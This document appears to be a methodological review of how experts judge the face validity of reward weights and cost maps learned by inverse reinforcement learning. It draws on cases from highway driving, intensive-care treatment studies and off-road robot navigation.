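# Expert face-validity review of learned reward weights and cost maps

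## What experts are asked to judge, and what face validity means

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what a person, called the demonstrator, was trying to achieve from a record of what that person did. The demonstrator may be a doctor managing a ventilator, a driver on a highway or an operator steering a robot over rough ground. The methods produce a reward function, a formula that scores situations, which researchers usually display as a short list of numbers or a colored map. They normally have no known correct answer to compare it with, so they often conduct an expert face-validity review, in which they show the list or map to someone who knows the work and ask whether it looks sensible.

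### Rewards and how to infer them

Reinforcement learning, the older problem, starts from a known reward and looks for good behavior. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, for example a patient's vital signs and laboratory values. An *action* is one of the choices open at that moment. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *reward* R(s) is a number attached to each state s, and the *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

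R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a clinical case in which only a few numbers define the reward. For the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Komorowski and colleagues (2018) set a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount of 0.99. That discount penalizes a late death almost as heavily as an early one.

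The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the behavior. Ng and Russell set it out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and gave two uses for it: acquiring a skill from an expert, and finding out what a natural system is optimizing. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues explain the appeal with the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If the robot copies an expert's turns, it has no example to follow at intersections the expert never visited, but if it infers that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route anywhere.

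Most rewards that reviewers see have a linear form:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ is a feature, a measured property of the situation, and each w is the weight that sets how much the feature adds to the reward or takes from it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published an early set of such weights. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, on a highway where the car was always faster than the traffic and sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. These are six of the fifteen weights for three of the styles:

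| Feature | Nice | Nasty | Middle lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −0.0767 | 0.2340 | 0.0094 |
| Off the road, left | −0.0439 | −0.1098 | −0.0108 |
| Left lane | 0.0077 | 0.0092 | −0.2765 |
| Middle lane | 0.0078 | 0.0487 | 0.8126 |
| Right lane | 0.0318 | 0.0576 | −0.5099 |
| Off the road, right | −0.0035 | −0.0056 | −0.0154 |

In the "nice" column, hitting a car has the most negative weight, leaving the road on the left has a less negative one, and leaving it on the right has a weight close to zero. The right lane's weight is about four times that of either other lane. The driver had set out to avoid collisions above all and to prefer the right lane to the middle and the middle to the left, so the weights have the expected signs and order.

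The sizes are harder to judge. In a linear reward, the ratio of two weights shows how much of one feature offsets the other. Here, one time step of collision cancels about 2.4 time steps in the right lane, or a quarter of a second of driving. No careful driver would accept that trade, yet the controller that Abbeel and Ng obtained from these weights almost never hit anything. The same reward also includes nine weights for other distances to the nearest car, which their table omits. In the "middle lane" column, whose driver ignored other cars, the collision weight is slightly positive but close to zero, at about one percent of the weight on the middle lane. A reviewer who looked only at the signs would wrongly conclude that this driver liked collisions.

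A cost map shows the same reward function over an area of ground, with the sign reversed. Each state s is a patch of terrain, its features φ(s) are properties such as slope or vegetation height, and its cost is −w·φ(s). A planner, the program that chooses the robot's route, adds up the costs along each possible path and picks the path with the lowest total. If a patch of short grass costs 1 and a patch of brush costs 5, the planner will cross up to four patches of grass to avoid one patch of brush. The map shows costs as colors, which the reviewer can compare with a photograph of the site. Exchange rates, such as the one between grass and brush, are also in the map but are harder to see.

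### Why there is usually nothing to check against

Chess is unusual in having a known reward (a win, a loss or a draw). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast it with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody has a formula. Abbeel and Ng remark that the "true" reward in driving is perhaps the driver's personal happiness, which is easy to state in English but not in a form a computer can use. Chadi and Mousannif, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications*, point out a further difficulty in medicine, where a reward written by hand depends on the experience of the clinician who writes it, which varies between clinicians.

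Researchers can get around the lack of a known true reward by choosing one themselves. In a separate experiment on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, Abbeel and Ng drew the rewards at random, used an optimal policy as the expert, and scored their method against those rewards. *IR³* (2026) does something similar with language models, taking five existing reward models as the truth and comparing the reconstructed reward with each. Such tests show whether a method can work, but not whether it worked on a particular hospital's records, where no one set the reward in advance.

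Theory does not show that the learned weights are correct either. The value of a policy π is w·μ(π), where w is the weight vector and μ(π) is the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. If a learned policy's totals are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its value differs from the demonstrator's by at most ε for every weight vector of length one or less, including the unknown true one. This guarantee covers only behavior. Many different weights can fit the same behavior, so a policy can be as good as the demonstrator's while the weights behind it are wrong. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged this. They had no true reward for the driving styles and no theorem about the weights, so they inspected the learned weights and reported that they "generally make intuitive sense."

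That sentence is a small face-validity review. One limit is that the same people had driven the car, built the method and judged the result. Another is that the review was possible only because the list was short. In work on Google Maps described by Rawat and Rust, Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward with 360 million parameters. Nobody could read through that many parameters, and the result they report is a 16 to 24 percent gain in route quality.

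### Where the term comes from

Face validity is the degree to which a result looks right to people who know the subject. The term comes from psychological testing, where it referred to whether a test appears to measure what it is meant to measure. Its meaning was already in dispute in 1947, when Charles Mosier published a critical examination of the concepts of face validity. In *Face Validity Revisited* (1985), Nevo proposed a definition with four facets and presented data suggesting that face validity can be measured reliably. Reliable ratings are consistent but not necessarily correct, since ten cardiologists can agree that a set of weights looks right and all be mistaken.

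Face validity now has low standing. LaPlume, in *Face validity*, a glossary entry for researchers, calls it subjective and informal, easy to obtain but weak. Methodologists often contrast it with construct validity, which concerns whether a test captures the underlying trait. *The Concept of Face Validity* (1979) argues that the usual understanding of this contrast is wrong and misleading, but concedes that the mistake had done little harm to research practice.

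Two related terms matter more for inferred rewards. The first, *content validity*, usually means that a test's questions cover the whole subject. For a reward, the equivalent concern is whether the list of features is complete. Abbeel and Ng name distance from pedestrians as something drivers care about, but their simulator has no such feature, which is reasonable for a highway. If the same weights were used on a city street, every one of them could still look right even though the most important one was missing. A reviewer who checked the weights one by one would have nothing to prompt them to notice the omission.

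A result has *predictive validity* if it predicts observations that were not used to produce it. The nearest equivalent for a learned reward is action matching on new records, which is the share of recorded decisions that a policy derived from the reward reproduces. A reward can score well on this measure with weights that look absurd, or score poorly with weights that look sensible.

The sense of "face validity" that best fits reward review comes from computer simulation. According to *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent and Balci, 2017), operations researchers wanted their models tested from the 1940s on, but for a long time getting a simulation to run at all left them little energy for testing. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) defines face validity as asking people who know the system whether the model, its behavior, or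 both are reasonable. Experts may inspect the model's internals, such as its equations, its flowchart or, in reward review, a list of weights, or they may examine its output, for example by watching a simulated car.

Sargent distinguishes face validity from predictive validation, which compares forecasts with the real system, and from what he calls a Turing test, in which experts try to tell the model's output from the system's. Both need data from the real system. Without such data, he says the main remaining method is to explore the model's output, with experts judging whether it is reasonable, and he warns that very high confidence is then usually unattainable. A demonstrator's reward presents much the same problem, because only the behavior is recorded, not the goal behind it.

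He also observes that experts usually know which way an output should move and often know its general size. The "nice" driver's weights suggest that the claim about size is optimistic for rewards. He thinks it is usually better for a model's users or an independent third party to decide whether the model is valid than for its developers to do so.

### Three questions behind one verdict

In Sargent's account a model is valid for a purpose, and a model that serves several purposes needs a separate check for each. Reviews of inferred rewards tend to skip this step. A reviewer who says "that looks sensible" may be answering any of these questions, perhaps without noticing which:

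- Is this what the demonstrators wanted?
- Is it what they should want?
- Would it produce good behavior?

What the demonstrators wanted is a question of fact about particular people. It is the question that matters to economists, who infer preferences to predict how people will respond to something new. Rawat and Rust give the example of Gillingham and colleagues (2022), who inferred what Danish car owners want under a very high tax on new cars and used those preferences to predict the effects of a lower tax. For that purpose, the inference succeeds if it recovers people's preferences accurately, even if those preferences are unwise. A reviewer needs to know these particular demonstrators to judge that accuracy, and general expertise may not be enough. Even having been the demonstrator may not be enough, since Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently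 specify a reward for driving well. People may recognize their own weights more easily than they can write them down, but that would need evidence.

What the demonstrators *should* want is a question of standards, separate from the factual question of what they do want. The "nasty" driver, for example, tried to hit as many cars as possible, and the inferred collision weight is large and positive. That weight describes the driver's aims correctly but is an appalling goal for a car. Clinical cases are less stark, but the same distinction applies. Riachi and colleagues argue that treating medical records as demonstrations of ideal care undermines the aim of improving on current practice, though they still see the inferred reward as a useful starting point. A senior physician may therefore reject a weight because the inference is wrong or because colleagues treat patients poorly, and the rejection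 alone does not show which.

An expert can also state a standard without looking at weights at all. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants had to choose the reward function that best matched a domain expert's preferences, and those preferences reached them as a ranking of 12 recorded runs. (The ranking came from the task's own performance measure, standing in for an expert.)

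Judging whether a reward would produce good behavior means making a prediction, and a reward that looks sensible can still produce bad behavior. Riachi and colleagues describe a sepsis study by Raghu and colleagues (2017) that used a reward penalizing high or rising organ-failure scores. A clinician would probably approve of that reward, but the resulting policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Raghu and colleagues attributed this to the small number of severe cases. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) gave a fuller explanation. The sickest patients in the records had all received aggressive treatment and had high organ-failure scores anyway, so treatment was associated with low reward, and the data included no untreated patients to show what withholding it would do. The designers wrote this reward by hand, but an inferred reward with the same terms would invite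 the same approval. The problem came from combining the reward with this data, so a reviewer could not have found it by looking at the weights alone.

Watching the behavior is a more direct test, but it has its own errors. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), people rated 257 video clips from 21 simulated tasks, and the paper compares their ratings with each benchmark's score. On two humanoid tasks, the raters caught an error in the benchmark's reward, which gave credit for upright, forward movement that they did not regard as walking or crawling. On tasks with an assistive robot arm, the raters were too generous because the arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, and they often could not see from the camera's distance whether the tool made contact.

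Some current work evaluates learned rewards without human judges. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) tests its recovered rewards by training controllers on them and counting successes, or by checking whether the reward separates good runs from poor ones. These tests answer the question about behavior, at least on those tasks, but not the other two questions.

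### Right and wrong verdicts

A reviewer either flags an item or accepts it, and the item either has a fault or is sound. That gives four outcomes:

| | The item has a fault | The item is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer flags it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Reviewer accepts it** | Miss | Correct acceptance |

The *hit rate* is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, or hits ÷ (hits + misses). The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags, or false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct acceptances). In a hypothetical set of 20 cost maps, 8 of them faulty, a reviewer who flags 6 of the faulty maps and 3 of the 12 sound ones has a hit rate of 75 percent and a false alarm rate of 25 percent. Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, because flagging every map gives a perfect hit rate and approving every map gives a false alarm rate of zero.

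Simulation researchers have had names for the two mistakes since Balci's doctoral work, published in 1981. Rejecting a valid model is the *model builder's risk*, which corresponds to the false alarm rate. Accepting an invalid one is the *model user's risk*, which corresponds to one minus the hit rate. Sargent holds that the user's risk is the one to keep small, because the user will act on the model.

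A typical published review covers one set of weights and ends in one approval. That approval belongs in the bottom row of the table, but nobody knows in which column, so it yields neither rate. To fill in the table, someone has to know beforehand which items are faulty, and "faulty" has to be defined relative to one of the three questions. The nasty driver's weights are sound if the reviewer is asked what that driver wanted, and faulty if the reviewer is asked what a car should do.

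## How clinicians have reviewed inferred treatment goals

Researchers have used medical records to infer treatment goals for low blood pressure, ventilation, infection, diabetes and cancer screening. In most of these studies, they judged the inferred reward themselves, comparing it with a guideline or with their own idea of good care. The most detailed account of a doctor examining a finished reward involves only one doctor, an intensive care specialist.

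### One intensivist's review

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, studied how intensivists treat hypotension (low blood pressure). Intensivists use intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they do not widely agree on how to apply the existing guidelines. The data came from the 2001 to 2012 records of 16,502 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which are in the public MIMIC-III database.

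Clinicians influenced the reward before it was fitted. In interviews, intensivists tended to think of a patient's condition in discrete categories, such as a blood pressure that is either acceptable or concerning. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez therefore divided each feature into low, medium and high ranges and gave the reward one value for every combination. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so they kept only five, chosen in consultation with clinicians: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, lactate (which rises when tissues lack oxygen) and creatinine (which rises when the kidneys fail). This gave 3⁵, or 243, combinations. The algorithm learned the boundaries between ranges and the 243 values, and a penalty on nonzero values left only about 73 that mattered.

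A policy derived from this readable reward matched 64.4 percent of the clinicians' recorded actions, compared with 71.1 percent for one derived from an unrestricted neural-network reward and 73.7 percent for one trained simply to imitate the clinicians. The main mismatches came at high doses, where Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspected that clinicians were responding to many things outside the five features. They showed the intensivist only the readable reward because they had no clear way to summarize the neural-network reward.

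The researchers asked a clinician how the learned ranges compared with those that lead clinicians to step up treatment. He concluded that the rewards matched what he and his colleagues were aiming for, which suggests he knew the rewards came from intensivists' records. The researchers do not mention any blinding.

The clinician thought the boundary of the high blood-pressure range made sense, and the low range for urine output matched his own cut-offs for acting. The boundary of the low blood-pressure range, about 47, was lower than he expected, but he thought it could still be right because a doctor might act at 55 to avoid 47. The ranges for heart rate, lactate and creatinine also differed from his. He hypothesized that fluids and vasopressors mainly target blood pressure and urine output, which would make weaker signals for the other variables reasonable.

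His defense of the boundary of 47 is good, because a reward describes states to avoid and doctors normally act before a patient reaches them. But the same defense would have worked just as well for 50 or 40. Only a boundary above the pressure at which he acts would have been hard to explain.

He then reviewed the reward values and confirmed that higher blood pressure and higher urine output are the goals of these treatments. He found the trends for the other three features consistent with better health. He accepted the very high and very low rewards but objected to the intermediate ones, where the model sometimes penalized creatinine levels more than blood pressure levels, because fluids and vasopressors can do much less for creatinine than for blood pressure.

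Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez found no strong overall signal for creatinine, possibly because the treatments do not control it directly. But its trend ran in the healthy direction, so they suggested that clinicians may be protecting it implicitly. Where it outweighed blood pressure, they suggested that the reward was only approximating the clinicians' behavior. Each explanation is plausible by itself, but together they could fit a weak, moderate or strong weight on creatinine.

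Repeated training gives better evidence about the intermediate values. Across runs, the combinations with extreme rewards, close to +1 or −1, stayed similar, while the order of the intermediate ones varied. The intensivist had therefore objected to an unstable part of the reward, so he is more likely to have found noise than an unusual goal. His approval of the extremes is harder to assess. Any doctor would expect low blood pressure, low urine output and a fast heart rate to be bad signs, and Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez report no run on shuffled treatment records to show whether the same extremes would have appeared anyway.

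The review increased the intensivist's confidence in choosing a reward for future work. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez reported no refit and left improvements based on his comments for later. They wrote that the ability to validate with experts "protects us from catastrophic outputs." One doctor's review of one reward is weak evidence for that claim, especially since the fault he noticed stayed in the published version.

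### Curves compared with reference ranges

Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, returned to hypotension with 9,404 intensive-care stays from the same database. Their reward depends on the patient's predicted state after treatment, because they believed that doctors choose treatments by thinking about what will happen next. They compared the linear form with an additive one:

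R = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a curve for one feature, and a reader can plot and inspect each curve separately. A linear reward is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, so it cannot be highest in a middle range such as normal body temperature.

The two forms matched clinicians' actions almost equally often, 74.8 percent of the time for the linear reward and 74.7 percent for the additive one. What they implied about the clinicians' goals was very different:

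| Feature | Additive reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | Falls sharply above 2 | Higher is better |
| Systolic blood pressure | Low is bad, but 200 is still good | Lower is better |
| Consciousness (Glasgow Coma Scale) | More conscious is better | Deeper coma is better |
| Urine output | Low is bad, especially below 50 | Less is better |
| Heart rate | Slower is better, even at 20 | Slower is better, even at 20 |

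Doctors do not treat hypotension to lower blood pressure or deepen a coma. Chang and colleagues think some signs in the linear model are reversed because they compensate for its poor fit on other, correlated features.

They explain why action matching missed these errors. During training, they had each policy partly imitate the clinicians directly. When they removed that part of the training, the additive model's action matching fell from 74.7 to 12.9 percent, so a policy can score well on this measure without a good reward behind it. A test on a simulated sepsis ward, where they had set the true reward, supports the same conclusion. In one setting the true reward was linear, and the linear model's policy earned 0.343 against 0.345 for the best possible policy, even though the model had the wrong sign for glucose. The error barely affected the policy's score, but a reviewer who knew the right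 direction could have found it at a glance.

Chang and colleagues judged the hospital curves themselves, so they knew which model had produced each one. They describe no clinician panel, and on their paper's checklist they marked the questions about human participants as not applicable. For mean blood pressure and lactate, they used a reward that clinicians had designed for an earlier project. For most other features, they compared the curves with normal ranges from public web pages, some from the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic and others from Healthline, WebMD and Wikipedia.

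Some of those ranges needed a clinician's review. The "normal" range for potassium starts at 2.5, which doctors regard as a serious deficiency. For blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, the listed range is 2.1 to 8.5, and Chang and colleagues count the additive curve's sharp drop at around 8 as similar to the guideline. That is the normal range in millimoles per liter, but American hospitals usually report the test in milligrams per deciliter, which makes the same range about 6 to 24. If the records used the American units, the reward dropped well inside the normal range and the apparent match was a coincidence.

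The researchers were more lenient with their own additive model than with the linear one. They concluded that the linear reward violated the goal of treatment because it favored low blood pressure, but when the additive reward favored a systolic pressure of 200, they called this an artifact of the tree-based method, whose curves stay flat at the ends. They also described its high reward for low blood oxygen as "likely another artifact." They had other grounds for preferring the additive model. It came closer to the true reward in simulations where that reward was nonlinear, and on the hospital data the linear model's policy prescribed only fluids, whereas the clinicians also used vasopressors. But the additive model's policy also departed from practice, treating more often and at higher doses than the clinicians did. There is strong evidence that the linear reward is wrong, but weaker evidence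 that the additive one is right.

The two hypotension studies also differ on where low blood pressure begins. The additive reward rises as mean pressure increases above 65, which Chang and colleagues count as a match with clinical targets, while the intensivist in the earlier study accepted a boundary near 47. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the studies used different time steps and the earlier reward had a second, higher boundary. Still, both figures came from the same hospital's records and were accepted.

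Bica, Jarrett and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, used a linear reward on predicted outcomes to study antibiotics. In records of 6,631 intensive-care patients, lowering temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. They compared this order with medical guidelines and called it consistent with clinical practice, since fever and a raised white cell count are warning signs of sepsis. Like Chang and colleagues, they compared their results with published literature rather than a reviewer's independent judgment. Their plot of these weights shows sizes but not signs, so readers cannot check it for the kind of reversed sign that Chang and colleagues later found.

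They ran a stronger test in simulation, where they set the expert's weights at −0.3 for tumor volume and −0.7 for side effects. After training each method ten times, they found that theirs recovered the weights best. They wrote that the hospital weights describe how doctors effectively behave, without assuming that doctors really calculate this way.

### Unexpected weights in diabetes and ventilation

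Sometimes the inferred reward plainly does not match expectations. *An Application of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Medical Records of Diabetes Treatment* (Asoh, Shiro and colleagues, 2013) used records of heart patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital, with 801 sequences of visits, each spanning about two years or longer. The only feature was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over several months. A domain expert suggested cut-offs of 6.0 and 8.0, which divided the results into normal, medium and severe.

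The algorithm inferred reward values, adding up to 1, of 0.01 for normal, 0.98 for medium and 0.01 for severe. Asoh and colleagues called this counter-intuitive, because doctors presumably want patients to reach the normal level. To check the result, they compared how well three rewards, each favoring a different level, explained the records. The log likelihood, where higher means a better fit, was −143,568 for the medium level, −159,878 for normal and −162,928 for severe. This comparison confirmed that the algorithm had found the best of the three rewards under its own assumptions, but it could not test those assumptions.

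Their clinical explanation was that keeping patients at the medium level may have been the best that doctors could realistically aim for, because about 65 percent of the recorded results were at that level and many patients were already there when they first came to the hospital. They also listed two possible faults in the model, which might be too simple and did not properly allow for differences among doctors and patients. The policy derived from the reward did not closely resemble the doctors' decisions. It gave drugs from four groups to patients at the medium level but from only one group to those at the severe level, which a diabetes specialist would probably question.

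Their formula suggests another explanation, which they do not discuss. The model gives each recorded pair of state s and treatment a the probability

exp(αQ(s, a)) / C

where Q is the long-run value of giving treatment a in state s, α sets how consistently doctors choose the better treatment, and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. Asoh and colleagues sum C over all states as well as all treatments. A reward can then fit the records better just by making the most common state valuable, whatever the doctors prescribed in it. Since the medium level was by far the most common, this alone would push the reward toward it. A doctor who saw only the three numbers could reject them or find a clinical reason for them, but could not have found this cause.

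Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, used the same kind of model but summed over treatments only, which avoids that problem. They used 707 hospital admissions to study when to take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative to give. Clinicians at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania guided the design of the reward's seven components, and the algorithm learned only their weights. It kept every weight between 0 and 1, so none could have the wrong sign.

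Equal weights would have been about 0.14 each. The learned weights were much higher for keeping vital signs in range (0.26) and for time on the ventilator (0.28), and much lower for going back on the ventilator after coming off (0.02). Yu and colleagues called the difference from equal weights surprising and presented it as a discovery about what doctors prioritize and a possible basis for new treatment protocols. They did not report that any clinician reviewed the weights.

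Their own results give reasons for caution. The learned weights matched 53.9 percent of doctors' combined decisions on ventilation and sedation, and equal weights matched 53.5 percent. Three sets of random weights matched only 14 to 24 percent, so the records ruled out some weightings but barely distinguished the learned weights from equal ones. The main conclusion, that doctors attend more to heart rate and breathing rate than to oxygen measures, rests partly on which patient features the resulting policies relied on. But the policy trained on equal weights, which were not learned from doctors, relied most on the same three features: age, heart rate and breathing rate.

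A clinician might also have questioned individual weights. Yu and colleagues name reintubation (putting a patient back on the ventilator) as one of the main factors in these decisions, yet its learned weight is close to zero. They describe the component for time on the ventilator as a penalty, but it has a plus sign in the printed formula, which would reward keeping a patient on the machine. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the largest weight in the reward has the opposite effect from the one they describe.

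Yu and colleagues' learned policy surprisingly matched sedative decisions more often for patients who had needed several intubations (63.4 percent) than for those whose treatment had gone well (44.5 percent). They suggested that the goals of less expert doctors are easier for the algorithm to infer. Their own table contradicts this explanation, because equal weights, which involve no inference of goals, produced nearly the same gap (62.8 and 44.4 percent).

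### Studies that judged something other than the weights

Other clinical studies mostly evaluated the decisions that followed from a reward. In *Generating Reward Functions using IRL Towards Individualized Cancer Screening*, Petousis, Han and colleagues compared screening recommendations based on learned rewards with those of physicians, using later diagnoses to judge which were right. They called the learned rewards sensible but did not ask physicians to review them. Invasive or malignant cancer had the lowest reward, as expected. However, they report that the method gives the lowest reward to the states patients visit least often. The reward for cancer looked right for this reason, and a similar dependence on frequency may explain why the Tokyo diabetes reward looked wrong.

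In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, Li and Burdick (2017) studied patients with spinal cord injuries and compared the inferred reward with an ideal reward, a standard that did not depend on how the result looked. Clinicians told each patient which way to move, and the ideal reward for a state was higher the more closely the movement followed that instruction. Li and Burdick used the correlation between the two rewards to score the patient's recovery, and left the clinical interpretation to physicians. Because the patient was the demonstrator, a low correlation could mean either that the patient moved poorly or that the algorithm inferred the reward poorly.

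Lim and Lee (2024), in *OMG-RL*, trained a neural network to capture clinicians' intentions when dosing heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They evaluated the resulting policy using the learned reward and a standard clotting measure. Ireddy and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Modelling Information Perceiving within Clinical Decision Support using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred rewards from physicians' ratings of diabetes predictions and interpreted the rewards themselves.

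Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, came closer to reviewing the reward. They used data on 4,488 hypotension patients and 6,224 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital, and grouped the measurements into 200 states for each condition. After fitting a first reward, they removed the half of the treatment histories that departed most from the consensus it implied, and fitted a second reward to the rest. They judged the change largely by whether the 25 states with the highest rewards had moved closer to normal clinical values. They report that a physician recommended normal values for filling in missing measurements, but they do not report that a physician reviewed the rewards.

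Bovenzi and colleagues had already judged plausibility when they prepared the data, removing extreme measurements and very small groups of patients because the algorithm otherwise tended to focus on "unreasonable states." Removing recording errors is sensible, but it also makes the learned reward more likely to look reasonable, so a reasonable appearance is weaker evidence in its favor.

One of Bovenzi and colleagues' sepsis results still looks odd. They describe the best states as closer to clinical norms after the pruning, and average heart rate did fall from 91 to 86. But the average fraction of oxygen in the air patients breathed rose from 0.97 to 1.00, which is pure oxygen. Chang and colleagues note that clinicians usually keep this fraction below 0.5, even on a ventilator, to avoid oxygen toxicity. The worst states also had averages above 0.9, so the problem may be in the data rather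 than the reward. Bovenzi and colleagues do not comment on the oxygen values, though an intensivist who saw the table would probably have asked about them.

They also tested whether the removed histories were linked to death in the hospital and found no link for either condition. They argued that death is only one outcome, and not the most nuanced, and that the histories might still be related to other outcomes. That is true, but a link with death would surely have counted in the method's favor.

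### Whether a match counted for more than a mismatch

In these studies, researchers usually took a match with expectations as support for the reward, and they did not investigate it further. Responses to mismatches varied more. The intensivist found a clinical reason for the cut-off of 47, and Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez attributed the creatinine values to imperfect fit. Asoh and colleagues proposed both a clinical reason and faults in the model. Yu and colleagues reported their mismatch as a finding. The clearest case of a mismatch leading to rejection is Chang and colleagues' linear reward, which was the alternative they were arguing against.

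Some of this flexibility is legitimate. One purpose of inferring goals from records is to find goals that clinicians pursue but do not mention, and researchers could not find them if they treated every surprise as an error. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez state this aim and also published their reviewer's objection. The problem is that the researchers decided what a mismatch meant only after seeing it.

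An approval is informative only if a faulty reward would have been less likely to get one. In terms of the rates defined earlier, approval multiplies the odds that a reward is sound by

(1 − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − hit rate)

Suppose a reviewer approves 95 percent of sound rewards and, because most oddities can be explained, 85 percent of faulty ones. If the reward had a 50 percent chance of being sound before the review, approval raises that chance only to about 53 percent. These figures are hypothetical, since none of the clinical studies measured either rate.

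Additional evidence can help to decide whether a mismatch is noise or a discovery. When training was repeated, the creatinine values varied from run to run, which suggested noise. For the ventilation weights, the comparison with equal weights suggested that the mismatch was not a discovery, but Yu and colleagues did not interpret it that way. Matches need the same checks, as the drop in reward for blood urea nitrogen shows.

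In the table below, the intensivist is the only judge who had not also helped to fit the model.

| Study | Who judged the reward | What they looked at | Verdict | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asoh and colleagues | The researchers | Three reward values | Counter-intuitive, perhaps a realistic target | Rechecked the fit, kept the result |
| Yu and colleagues | The researchers | Seven weights | Surprising, reported as doctors' priorities | Nothing reported |
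| Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez | One practicing intensivist | Ranges and reward values for five features | Extremes accepted, some intermediate values rejected | His confidence rose, no refit reported |
| Bica and colleagues | The researchers, using guidelines | Sizes of the weights | Consistent with practice | Nothing reported |
| Chang and colleagues | The researchers, using reference ranges | Curves for 29 features | Additive mostly right, linear often backward | Preferred the additive reward |
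| Bovenzi and colleagues | The researchers, using normal values | States with the highest and lowest rewards | Closer to normal after pruning | Removed implausible states before the reported fit |

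## How roboticists have judged learned cost maps

Robotics engineers often judge a cost map by looking at it and asking whether it makes sense, as the intensivist did with the hypotension reward. They can also let an unproven map steer a vehicle over rough ground and count how often a safety driver has to step in, whereas no hospital would let an unproven reward guide treatment. Their studies therefore give a better idea of whether a map that looks right also works.

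### How driven paths become a cost map

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning*, divided the ground around a vehicle into 10,000 square cells, each 25 centimeters wide. They trained a neural network to give every cell a cost by repeating four steps:

1. The network reads the features of the cells (here, the height of the highest point in each) and assigns costs.
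2. A planner finds the best routes under those costs, between the start and the end of a recorded drive.
3. The program counts how often the planner's routes visit each cell, and how often the driver's path does.
4. The program adjusts the network to raise the cost of cells that the planner visits too often and lower the cost of cells that it visits too rarely.

The push on the cost of a cell s is proportional to

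μ_P(s) − μ_D(s)

where μ_P(s) is the planner's expected number of visits to the cell and μ_D(s) is the driver's. If the planner cuts through a bush and the driver goes around it, the bush becomes more expensive and the detour becomes cheaper. Because the network sees only features, similar bushes elsewhere become more expensive too.

If neither the expert driver nor the planner visits a cell, training does not directly adjust its cost, which then depends entirely on which other cells it resembles. Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, report that earlier researchers found poor costs for such cells, and that another group responded by pulling the cost of unvisited cells toward zero. A tidy background on a map may therefore come from such a rule rather than from the drivers' behavior.

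Engineers rarely write down what they look for in a cost map, but Guaman Castro, Triest and colleagues did in *How Does It Feel?* (2022). They drove an all-terrain vehicle around their test site by remote control and "visually analyzed" the maps it produced. They noted that grass had a higher cost than smooth dirt, large patches of gravel had a higher cost than smooth ground, and the borders between terrains were usually visible. Their network had learned its costs from the vehicle's vibration, not from a driver's choices, but engineers look for the same things in maps learned through inverse reinforcement learning.

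Parts of these maps were not learned. Guaman Castro and colleagues gave every unknown area a cost of 0.5, and they added a separate layer for tall obstacles because the vehicle had never driven over anything it could not cross. They also compared the vibration cost with human judgment by having three people rate the difficulty of 220 five-second drives from 1 to 5. The average rating had a correlation of 0.66 with the vibration cost. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because they had chosen the range of vibration frequencies that best matched the same ratings.

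### Hand-made and learned costs on the Crusher vehicle

Engineers originally made cost maps by hand. They wrote a formula, watched the robot drive and changed the numbers when it did something wrong. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) called this one of the "black arts" of mobile robotics in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*. They worked on Crusher, a robot vehicle that could cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation.

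Crusher planned its long routes on an overhead map, which engineers had made by sorting satellite images into terrain classes and choosing a cost for each class. For the learned version, an expert only had to draw example paths on the images. In a timed comparison on 2 square kilometers, the hand-made map took an hour of expert time and the example paths took 12 minutes.

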